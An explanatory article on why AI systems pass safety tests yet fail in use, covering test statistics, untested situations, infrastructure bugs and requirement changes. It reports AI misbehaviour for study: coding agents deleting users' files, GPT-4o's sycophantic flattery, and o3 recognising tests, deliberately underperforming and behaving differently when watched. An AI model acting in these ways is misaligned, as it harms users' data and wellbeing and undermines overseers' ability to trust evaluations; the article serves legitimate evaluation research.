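# Explaining why a deployed AI system failed after passing its safety tests

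## What a passed safety test claims and what a later failure contradicts

Developers test AI systems for harmful behaviour before release and offer the results as grounds for thinking the systems safe enough to use. Occasionally a system that passed goes on to produce, for some user, the behaviour its developer had tested for. Explaining such a failure means finding out what caused the behaviour and working out whether the failure conflicts with the test result. The failure conflicts with the result only if the test supported some belief about how the system would behave in use. The people who do this work draw on aviation accident investigation, statistics, machine learning and the philosophy of science.

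A *safety check* is a test with a stated pass condition, run to support a claim that a system will not behave in some harmful way. A *safety claim* is a statement that a given system, used under given conditions, keeps a given harm below a given level. An *incident* is an event in which a system's behaviour caused harm or broke a stated safety requirement. Official definitions of an incident tend to require actual harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers events in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Under the OECD definition, an event that could plausibly lead to such harm is only a "hazard". The wider definition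 used here is more useful for judging a safety claim, because software that deletes a customer's files against its requirements has broken those requirements even if the customer kept a backup.

A *contributing cause* is a factor without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. This wording follows Annex 13, the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for accident investigation, which the airline pilots' federation IFALPA quotes in its position paper *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023). Under those rules, identifying such a factor does not assign fault to anyone. Most incidents have several contributing causes. *Interpretability* is the study of what a model computes internally, to explain its behavior.

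### The system is more than the model

A language model is a neural network whose adjustable numbers, called weights, turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting model predicts text well but is bad at refusing harmful requests. Post-training then adjusts the weights towards other goals, for example by having people judge answers and reinforcing the ones they prefer.

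A trained model outputs probabilities for the possible next tokens. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Given the same request twice, a system can therefore ask before deleting a file on one run and delete it without asking on the next. One clean run shows little, so an analyst has to report how often a behaviour occurs.

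A deployed AI system includes more than the model. A system prompt, which the developer writes and the user usually never sees, sets out how the model should behave. Scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's input and acts on its output, connects it to tools such as a browser or a file store. Filters may block some inputs or outputs. Any of these can change the system's behaviour while the weights stay the same. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 a modified system prompt led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. CSET reports that many users found the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 unwilling to criticise China's ruling party, and that those refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently. CSET thinks the scaffold can matter as much as the model for an *agent*, a system that carries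 out tasks through tools.

A deployed system also includes its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding agent, describes a default "sandbox" that disables network access and confines file edits to the user's current workspace. Users can approve commands that run outside the sandbox. Two customers with identical weights may therefore be running systems that can do very different amounts of damage.

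### A thousand clean trials

The same card describes a safety check on data loss. Even a harmless-sounding instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run commands that destroy files, and OpenAI had noticed that its models were more likely to attempt this when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone, and built an evaluation of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI also ran its destructive-actions evaluation on the later GPT-5.5.

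A simpler, hypothetical check of the same kind illustrates the reasoning. A company sells an office agent, which is a language model with a system prompt and tools to read, write, move and delete files in a customer's document store. Before release, the company tests the agent on 1,000 clerical tasks in mock document stores. The agent passes if it never deletes a file without the user's permission, and it never does. The company then claims that in customers' ordinary use the agent deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 task in 1,000. Some weeks later, a customer asks the agent to tidy a shared folder, and it deletes a set of contracts that nobody had told it to remove.

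None of the 1,000 trials involved that customer. To apply the results to the customer, the company relied on *auxiliary assumptions*, which must hold for a test result to bear on a claim. Its inference depends mainly on four of them.

The agent in the customer's account has to be the system the company tested, with the same weights, system prompt, tools, permissions and token-sampling settings. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that minor changes to prompting, scaffolding or token budgets can markedly improve an agent's results, so a trivial difference in set-up can flip a reported result. A new system prompt in the week after the test could be enough to make this assumption false.

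Customers' tasks also have to resemble the test tasks in whatever respects affect deletion. Kaur (2026) states this mathematically in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Let Q be the distribution of situations in the test and P the distribution in use. A clean run on draws from Q limits the harm rate under Q. It places no upper limit on the rate under P unless some further assumption links the two, since the harm might occur only in situations that are extremely rare under Q and nearly universal under P. Suppose the office agent deletes only from folders that several people share, and the mock stores hardly ever contained one. The agent could then pass a thousand trials and still cause a disaster at a firm that keeps everything in shared folders. Developers sometimes disclaim the link between test and use. OpenAI published conversational tests of disallowed content for GPT-5.3-Codex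 and added that it did not believe they reflected real-world risk for a model meant for coding. Test and use can differ in many ways, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

A test result also depends on how failure is measured. A script that searches the logs for delete commands will miss an agent that overwrites a contract with an empty file. The unit being counted matters too. In an example Kaur examines, the AI company Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led its model Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted the prompts, not the responses. Users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

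Finally, the clean record has to reflect a low rate rather than luck. If the agent's true rate under test conditions is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no deletion in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 1,000, an agent exactly at the company's limit would pass 37 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the usual 95 per cent upper bound, which is close to 3/n. For the office agent that is 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 334. On Kaur's figures, it takes about 3,000 clean trials to keep the chance of a lucky pass below 5 per cent when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The company therefore claimed a limit about three times lower than its data supported, even before any customer used the product. These calculations also assume that the trials were independent. If the 1,000 tasks were ten variations on each of 100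 templates, with a correlation of just 0.1 between results within a template, the standard correction that Kaur applies would make them equivalent to roughly 530 independent tasks.

Other papers draw these distinctions differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses three concepts from measurement theory: construct validity (the procedure measures the intended property), ecological validity (the setting approximates real use) and inference validity (the measurements support the conclusions). In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) treats each extension of a result, whether to further cases, to a capability, or to another system or site, as a separate step that needs its own evidence. Reynolds uses a case from legal research to show that a benchmark and a deployment study can each be sound without evidence that links one to the other. The categories can also shift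 with the purpose of the test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, the same token limit can count as a flaw in the test or as a mismatch with real use, depending on what the test is supposed to measure.

### What the deleted contracts refute

The hypothesis that the agent rarely deletes files without permission, combined with the four assumptions, implies that customers will see almost no unauthorised deletions. The loss of the contracts counts against that prediction, but it doesn't show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem around the turn of the 20th century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out his argument. A hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with many other beliefs, such as those about instruments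 and surroundings, so a failed prediction shows that at least one member of the group is false but not which one. In symbols, if the hypothesis H and the assumptions A₁ to A₄ together imply the prediction O, then not-O implies only that at least one of the five is false.

Duhem's own example was an experiment by Foucault. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment indicated the opposite. The physicist Arago seems to have thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that it refuted, as a whole, the group of propositions from which Newton and his successors had derived the speeds, and that someone who cared enough could have kept the claim that light consists of particles and changed another proposition in the group.

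The company is in the same position. Perhaps its agent deletes files more readily than anyone thought and the clean trials were lucky. Perhaps an update changed the system prompt, or shared folders really are different. Each explanation accepts the record of 1,000 clean trials but gives a different reason why the claim doesn't follow from it. Unlike in Duhem's case, the bundle makes deletions improbable rather than impossible, so a single deletion counts against it without strictly contradicting it.

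The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and held that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. A company with a product to defend has an obvious motive to keep the safety claim and blame the test conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes questions that the present evidence leaves open from questions that all possible evidence would leave open. An AI incident often raises the first kind, so the uncertainty need not last. Investigators may have a log of what the agent received and did, and they can rerun the agent if the developer kept the exact version and settings.

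The company needs to find out which instructions, files, settings and tool calls made up the incident, which factors contributed to it, and what it may now claim about its agent. It can sometimes answer one of these questions without answering another. A log may record the exact delete command but not why the model issued it, and the company can remove the delete tool without ever finding out. More often, the company needs the explanation before it can make a new claim, because "fewer than 1 in 1,000, except in shared folders" is worth asserting only if shared folders did contribute to the deletion.

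### Failures the claim allowed for

Somebody should also check whether the failure contradicts the claim. One confirmed case disproves a claim that the agent *never* deletes files without permission, which no finite number of trials could have established anyway. A claim that it does so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks allows some failures. If customers have given the agent 50,000 tasks, one deletion is consistent with the claim, which allows nearly 50. If the deletion came within the first 20 tasks, the claim is doubtful, because an agent that met it would delete a file without permission that early less than 2 per cent of the time. Judging the claim therefore requires the number of tasks as well as the number of failures, and companies hold the task count. A failure that the claim allows is still an incident worth investigating.

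Some failures are of a kind that nobody tested for. Suppose the office agent had emailed the contracts to the wrong client. If the trials looked only for deletions, the claim about deletions still stands. But if the company had advertised the agent as "safe with your files", the email would count against that claim, because it covers far more of what can go wrong. An untested failure may also expose a gap in the developer's safety case, which is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

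Real incidents are not always easy to classify. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, in a statement for OpenAI reproduced by Simon Willison (2026), said the company had investigated a handful of reports. Most commonly, he said, the user had turned on full access without the sandbox or automatic review, and the model had tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory. It then deleted the home directory by mistake. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), classes the event as an incident because the harm had already happened, though the site marks this rationale as AI-generated.

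It is hard to say whether OpenAI's claims had allowed for these deletions. OpenAI had anticipated the problem, since the model's system card has a section on accidental data destruction. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the card documents that the model can take destructive actions where it should have asked the user, and OpenAI says that system prompts urging persistence make this worse. Documenting this tendency does not establish its rate, and neither does a handful of reports without the total number of full-access sessions. These typical cases would not contradict a claim limited to the default, sandboxed configuration. But OpenAI said, as The Decoder reports, that the deletions were extremely rare and should not happen at all, even in unprotected mode. By that standard, each deletion counts as a failure, whatever the rate.

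## Why a system can pass a test and fail in use

A clean test record and a later failure, such as the office agent's deletion of the contracts, can both be genuine. The agent may have passed by luck. Customers may have put it in situations the test left out, or the company may have served them a different system from the one it tested. The test may have measured the wrong thing. The model may have behaved differently because it detected the test. The requirement may have been unclear, or may have changed since the test. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same failure, but each tends to leave different evidence, and an investigator can often rule some out from records alone.

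### Too few trials

A system can pass a test and fail in use by chance, even when the test matches real use. Suppose the agent deletes a file without permission at the same rate p in every task, mock or real. After n trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on p used earlier is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At the office agent's bound of 0.3 per cent, 100,000 uses would produce about 300 failures. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but 1,000 trials are too few to determine how much lower.

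After failures in use, an investigator can check whether chance is a believable explanation. Suppose 1,000 test runs produced no failures and the first 1,000 uses produced five. If test and use share the same failure rate, each failure was equally likely to occur in either group, so the chance that all five occurred in use is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The investigator doesn't need to know the rate. With n test runs, m uses and k failures, all of them in use, the chance is approximately (m/(n + m))ᵏ. If the five failures had come from 100,000 uses, the chance would be (100/101)⁵, or about 95 per cent, and the small size of the test would be enough to explain why it found no failures.

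A probability of one in 32 is only suggestive. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but five deletions for one customer who runs the same task every morning are closer to one failure than to five. It also assumes that nobody chose the comparison after seeing the results. An investigator who picks the worst 1,000 uses out of a million because the complaints came from there will find a difference whether or not the underlying failure rates differ. Incomplete reporting has the opposite effect and makes failures in use look rarer than they are. The company graded every test run but hears only about the deletions that customers notice and report, so the real count in use may be higher than five.

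If chance is the whole explanation, the failures should show no pattern by date, server or type of task, and a longer run of the original test should produce failures too. Five failures in a combined 2,000 test runs and deployed uses suggest a common rate of 0.25 per cent, so 10,000 repeat trials on the same version should produce about 25 failures.

The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows the bad behaviour. A request that a model refuses nearly every time can still have an elicitation probability above zero, which repeated sampling will reveal. A large deployment contains more queries than a test, so its worst queries are likely to have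 higher elicitation probabilities, and the method estimates how much higher.

The estimate comes from how elicitation probabilities rise among the most dangerous test queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴ and the most dangerous 0.1 per cent at least 10⁻³. Going from 1 query in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the size of the exponent by 0.75, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold step will do the same, reducing it to 2.25 for 1 query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for 1 in 100,000. The worst query among 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 2 per cent of the time, although no query in the test came near that figure. In general, if only 1 query in n has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or more, the method assumes that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. Jones and colleagues motivate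 this assumption with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test.

The researchers tried the method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the experiments scored the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a keyword within it, because sampling whole answers thousands of times takes a lot of computation. When the researchers used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all their settings for this forecast. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values instead of only the highest. Underestimates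 are worse than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The researchers also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and ten data points are few for fitting a curve. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and use draw their queries from the same distribution, so their method accounts only for scale. This makes it useful for investigating a failure as well as for testing before release. If a forecast made by sampling the old test queries many more times roughly matches the number of failures that occurred, the investigator has little reason to look for a further cause. If the forecast is far lower, something probably differed between the test and actual use.

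### Situations the test left out

A test can sample heavily from one part of a system's use and barely cover another. A well-known example is a test with many short conversations and few long ones. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a test conversation of five replies has about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing at least one harmful reply, while a conversation of 500 replies has about a 39 per cent chance. The chance per reply may also rise as the conversation goes on.

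In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025 after several cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI reported no experiment and gave no failure rates by length, so the post shows that the company had seen the problem but not how large it was. The post also describes another fault, in which the classifiers that block harmful content underestimated its severity, so a harmful answer late in a long conversation could come from either fault.

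A week after the August post, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the updated model was over 95 per cent reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help with risks that become clear only over time. It reported that in tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe-response performance improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. In a further update, OpenAI described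 new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health and said that a court had coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

These figures all come from OpenAI's own tests. They are good evidence of improvement on the conversations OpenAI simulated, but weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought of. Reliability of 95 per cent also means that up to 1 in 20 of the difficult test cases still got a response OpenAI didn't want. Length can be a problem for agents as well as for chat. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model failed in ways existing evaluations had missed.

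When an untested situation causes the failures in use, they share some feature that was rare or absent in the test. An investigator can sort the failures and the test cases by length, language, tools and file type, then count the test cases that had the suspect feature. That count replaces n in the bound. If only 20 of 1,000 test conversations ran past 100 messages, and none of the 20 failed, the upper bound for long conversations is about 14 per cent, even if none of the other 980 failed either. Developers can also search real use for situations they didn't anticipate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to read real interactions and identify unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond.

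Every incident has some feature that no test case shared, even if it is just the customer's name. Such a feature explains the failure only if it changes the failure rate, and an investigator needs an experiment to show that it does.

### A different system from the one tested

The best public account of a changed system is about answer quality, not safety. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that made its Claude models' answers intermittently worse between August and early September 2025. The bugs were in the infrastructure that serves the models. Anthropic runs the models on three families of chip and through several cloud platforms, and aims to give users equally good answers on all of them.

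The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests when it appeared on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers made it much worse, and the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud platform, the bug affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests.

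The other two bugs arrived with deployments on 25 and 26 August and affected how the system picked its next token. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. The remaining bug was harder to find. To save time, the system used an approximate method to pick out the most probable tokens, and with some configurations a compiler error made the method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

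Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all missed the problem. Anthropic says the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The problem was hard to detect partly because it affected so few requests. If Anthropic had sent 500 independent test prompts through the public service in mid-August, only about four would have reached a wrong server. Sticky routing would also have undermined any calculation that assumed the same failure rate for every request, because one user could contribute dozens of failures with the same origin.

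Failures caused by changes outside the model's weights tend to start on the date of a deployment and cluster by platform or server, and they stop when engineers reverse the change. An investigator should therefore begin by comparing the tested configuration with the one that handled the failed request, including the system prompt, the token-selection code and the server. Rerunning the old test on the live service is a useful second step, and Anthropic now says it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Anthropic reported no harmful behaviour from these bugs, but changes outside the weights can affect more than quality. For example, a modified system prompt led to Grok's "white genocide" replies.

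### A test that measured something else

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI treated this as a possible safety problem because some people rely on ChatGPT emotionally or use it when they are unwell.

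OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that the GPT-4o update had passed. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, but none of the evaluations used for release decisions tracked sycophancy.

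Expert testers who had spent time with the model told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and has since called this the wrong decision.

All of those numbers may have been accurate. Users probably did like the new version, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. But the A/B test couldn't independently check the change in training, because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just added ratings of this kind as a reward signal. A model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing would have scored better in the test because of that fault.

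OpenAI's two accounts of the cause differ in detail. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The longer account, from 2 May, calls its findings an early assessment and describes a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also said that the model's memory of earlier chats could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Going back to the previous version restored more balanced answers, which ties the behaviour to the update as a whole but doesn't show which part was responsible. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

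If a test measured the wrong property, the failure is often already in the saved test outputs. The investigator can have people, or another model, grade those outputs for the behaviour that later caused trouble. An old transcript full of flattery, for example, suggests that the test measured the wrong property. If the old outputs look fine, the cause is probably elsewhere, perhaps in long conversations or in memory that the test accounts didn't have. Grading saved outputs would also expose a log-searching script that misses overwritten contracts.

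### A model that recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is probably in a test. Unrealistic details can make a test easy to recognise. For example, the office agent's mock document store might hold six files, all created on the same afternoon, with one labelled "do not delete". Recognition makes the test result less reliable only if it changes the model's behaviour, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

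Some of the evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 model through a part of its training that rewarded it for solving hard tasks. This part included no alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions. Even so, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Earlier work on o3 had found that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. In samples of real use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about tests or oversight in about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies. If the remarks influence behaviour, a test in which they are common may not reliably predict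 how a model behaves in use.

Reasoning about oversight and rewards doesn't reliably accompany good behaviour. In one scenario, which tempts a model to underperform on purpose, such reasoning rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of runs between an earlier stage of o3's training and its release. Misbehaviour also rose, from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In another scenario, about falsifying logs, both the reasoning and the misbehaviour fell steeply. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing down its other reasons.

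Studies of other models also conflict. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bharadwaj cites work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how readily models comply when they do and don't judge that someone is observing them, and found a gap of more than 1 per cent in only 5 of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness has limited effect on behaviour.

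The disagreement may arise partly because awareness of being tested can push behaviour either way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply with a harmful request more readily if it thinks there are no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two kinds of remark in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. To test whether the remarks affected compliance, the researchers inserted them into reasoning that had contained none, and 10 of the 11 insertions moved compliance in the predicted direction. This is strong evidence, but only about one model and one set of prompts. An average over both kinds of remark could be near zero even if each had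 a large effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that a model's ability to recognise a test varies independently of its tendency to act on that recognition.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave 1,000 prompts from an honesty test to six open-weight models. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no stated awareness of being tested, though the models' internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that anyone who monitors only a model's output will miss awareness that the model acts on without stating it. Stated awareness can also stop an assessment. Heidari and colleagues mention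 an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on the evaluation so often.

Developers have responded by building tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations and replacing the older model's last answer with one from the new model. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 label conversations as real or as evaluations, it labelled real traffic as an evaluation 5.4 per cent of the time, simulated traffic 5.1 per cent of the time, and traditional tests, made up mostly of synthetic examples, almost 100 per cent of the time. OpenAI also registered its predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 before that model's release. Across all the releases it studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were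 around a factor of ten. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full study.

Simulation can also miss some failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Replayed conversations can't show what people will do with abilities the older model lacked. OpenAI usually simulates only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from another model, so the simulation could miss a failure that develops over many of the new model's own replies. It is somewhat reassuring that, in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several replies didn't meaningfully improve its estimates. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, and with enough supporting information,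 the simulated runs became almost impossible to tell from real ones.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) propose using public chat records instead in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* In OpenAI's comparison, predictions from 100,000 conversations in the public WildChat collection were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent company data.

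An investigator can look for evaluation awareness most easily in the reasoning saved from the tests. If the model remarked on being tested in many runs and behaved better in those runs, awareness is a plausible explanation for the pass. The comparison can't prove it, since the tasks that prompted the remarks may also have been easier. A better test keeps the task the same and removes the signs that it is artificial. The failure rate should rise if the model was behaving well only because it recognised the test.

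### An unclear or changed requirement

Sometimes people disagree about whether the system failed. The office agent must not delete files "without permission", but a customer who asks it to tidy a folder may or may not have given permission to delete duplicates. If the company's graders thought the request implied permission and the customer thought it didn't, the same deletion would pass in the test and count as an incident in use. An investigator can check this by giving the written requirement and the log to several reviewers who haven't heard the company's view. If the reviewers disagree, the requirement's wording is part of the explanation.

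Requirements also change after a test. OpenAI's August 2025 post says that its first mental-health safeguards prioritised acute self-harm. They could miss, for example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might subtly encourage him. OpenAI then widened its aims. An addendum to its GPT-5 system card explains that OpenAI created new evaluation sets for the October update and compared the update with the August version. According to heise's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*, GPT-5 showed the desired behaviour in 27 per cent of conversations that suggested psychosis or mania before the update, and in 92 per cent after it.

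Those figures can't show that the August version failed a test it had once passed. A self-harm evaluation provides little evidence about mania, so the old result may have been correct but irrelevant to the new aim. Something similar happened after the sycophancy release. The Model Spec had already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI now decided to treat personality and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

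A company can easily abuse this explanation by deciding after an incident that its requirement never covered the case. Dated documents are the best protection against this. The investigator should find the wording in force on the day of the test, grade both the test runs and the incident against it, and then grade both again against the current wording. If only the current wording makes the incident a failure, the earlier claim still holds as written, although the harm to the user is just as great.

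### Where to look first

The same pattern of failures can have several causes. A model that fails in long conversations may be following its safety training less as the conversation grows. But Anthropic's postmortem shows that long and short requests can also run on different groups of servers, so the cause may be the change of servers rather than the length. Comparing configurations is quick and can save weeks of work on the model, if the company kept the records. Regrading saved outputs also takes little work. Once the company has counted its uses, the common-rate calculation takes a minute, and it can show that there is no difference between testing and use to explain.

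| Explanation | Expected trace | First check to run |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Failures show no pattern by date, server or task; a longer run of the old test starts to fail at a similar rate | Count failures and uses, and calculate the chance that a common rate would put every failure in use |
| Situations the test left out | Failures share a feature, such as length, that was rare in the test | Count the test cases that had the feature and recalculate the upper bound from those alone |
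| A different system | Failures begin at a deployment or cluster by platform, and stop when engineers reverse the change | Compare the tested configuration with the one that handled the failed request |
| A test that measured something else | The unwanted behaviour is already present in outputs that passed | Regrade saved test outputs for the behaviour that caused the incident |
| A model that recognises the test | Reasoning in test runs mentions tests or graders, or failures become more common when the task looks less artificial | Search saved test reasoning for such remarks and compare behaviour with and without them |
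| An unclear or changed requirement | Reviewers disagree about whether the event was a failure, or the verdict depends on which version of the requirement they use | Grade the test runs and the incident against the wording in force at the time of the test, then against the current wording |

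## Reconstructing the incident and finding its contributing causes

Most of the checks in that table need records, some of which the company may not have kept. Before asking why the office agent deleted the contracts, an investigator has to establish what the agent received, what it did and in what order.

### The record of the incident

Ezell and colleagues describe the records developers should keep. To identify the system, an investigator needs the exact versions of the model and the surrounding software, plus the sampling settings. These include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the random seed, the starting number the software uses to generate that randomness. To follow the events, the investigator needs everything that went into the model (the system prompt, the user's request, and the contents of any file or web page it opened) and everything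 that came out, including its written reasoning and tool calls.

The scaffolding needs its own log. Suppose the office agent asked to move the contracts to another folder, and a bug in the scaffolding deleted the originals before the copy had finished. The model's output would contain a harmless request and the document store's log would contain a deletion, so investigators would have to compare the two to find the bug.

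Ezell and colleagues also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For the office agent, that means the names, contents and permissions of the files when the agent first listed the folder. The folder a week later is a poor substitute, because the customer has probably restored many of the files from old emails by then.

Companies don't keep such records for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. A customer who doesn't notice that the contracts are missing until a quarterly review may find that the records are gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing records longer for risky uses, such as financial decisions, even if nothing has gone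 wrong yet.

### Why a replay may not reproduce the failure

With a full record, an investigator can restore the folder, repeat the customer's request and see whether the agent deletes the contracts again. A few replays without a deletion prove very little. If the agent deletes the contracts in 1 of every 200 runs from that starting point, the investigator needs about 600 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once (the rule of three).

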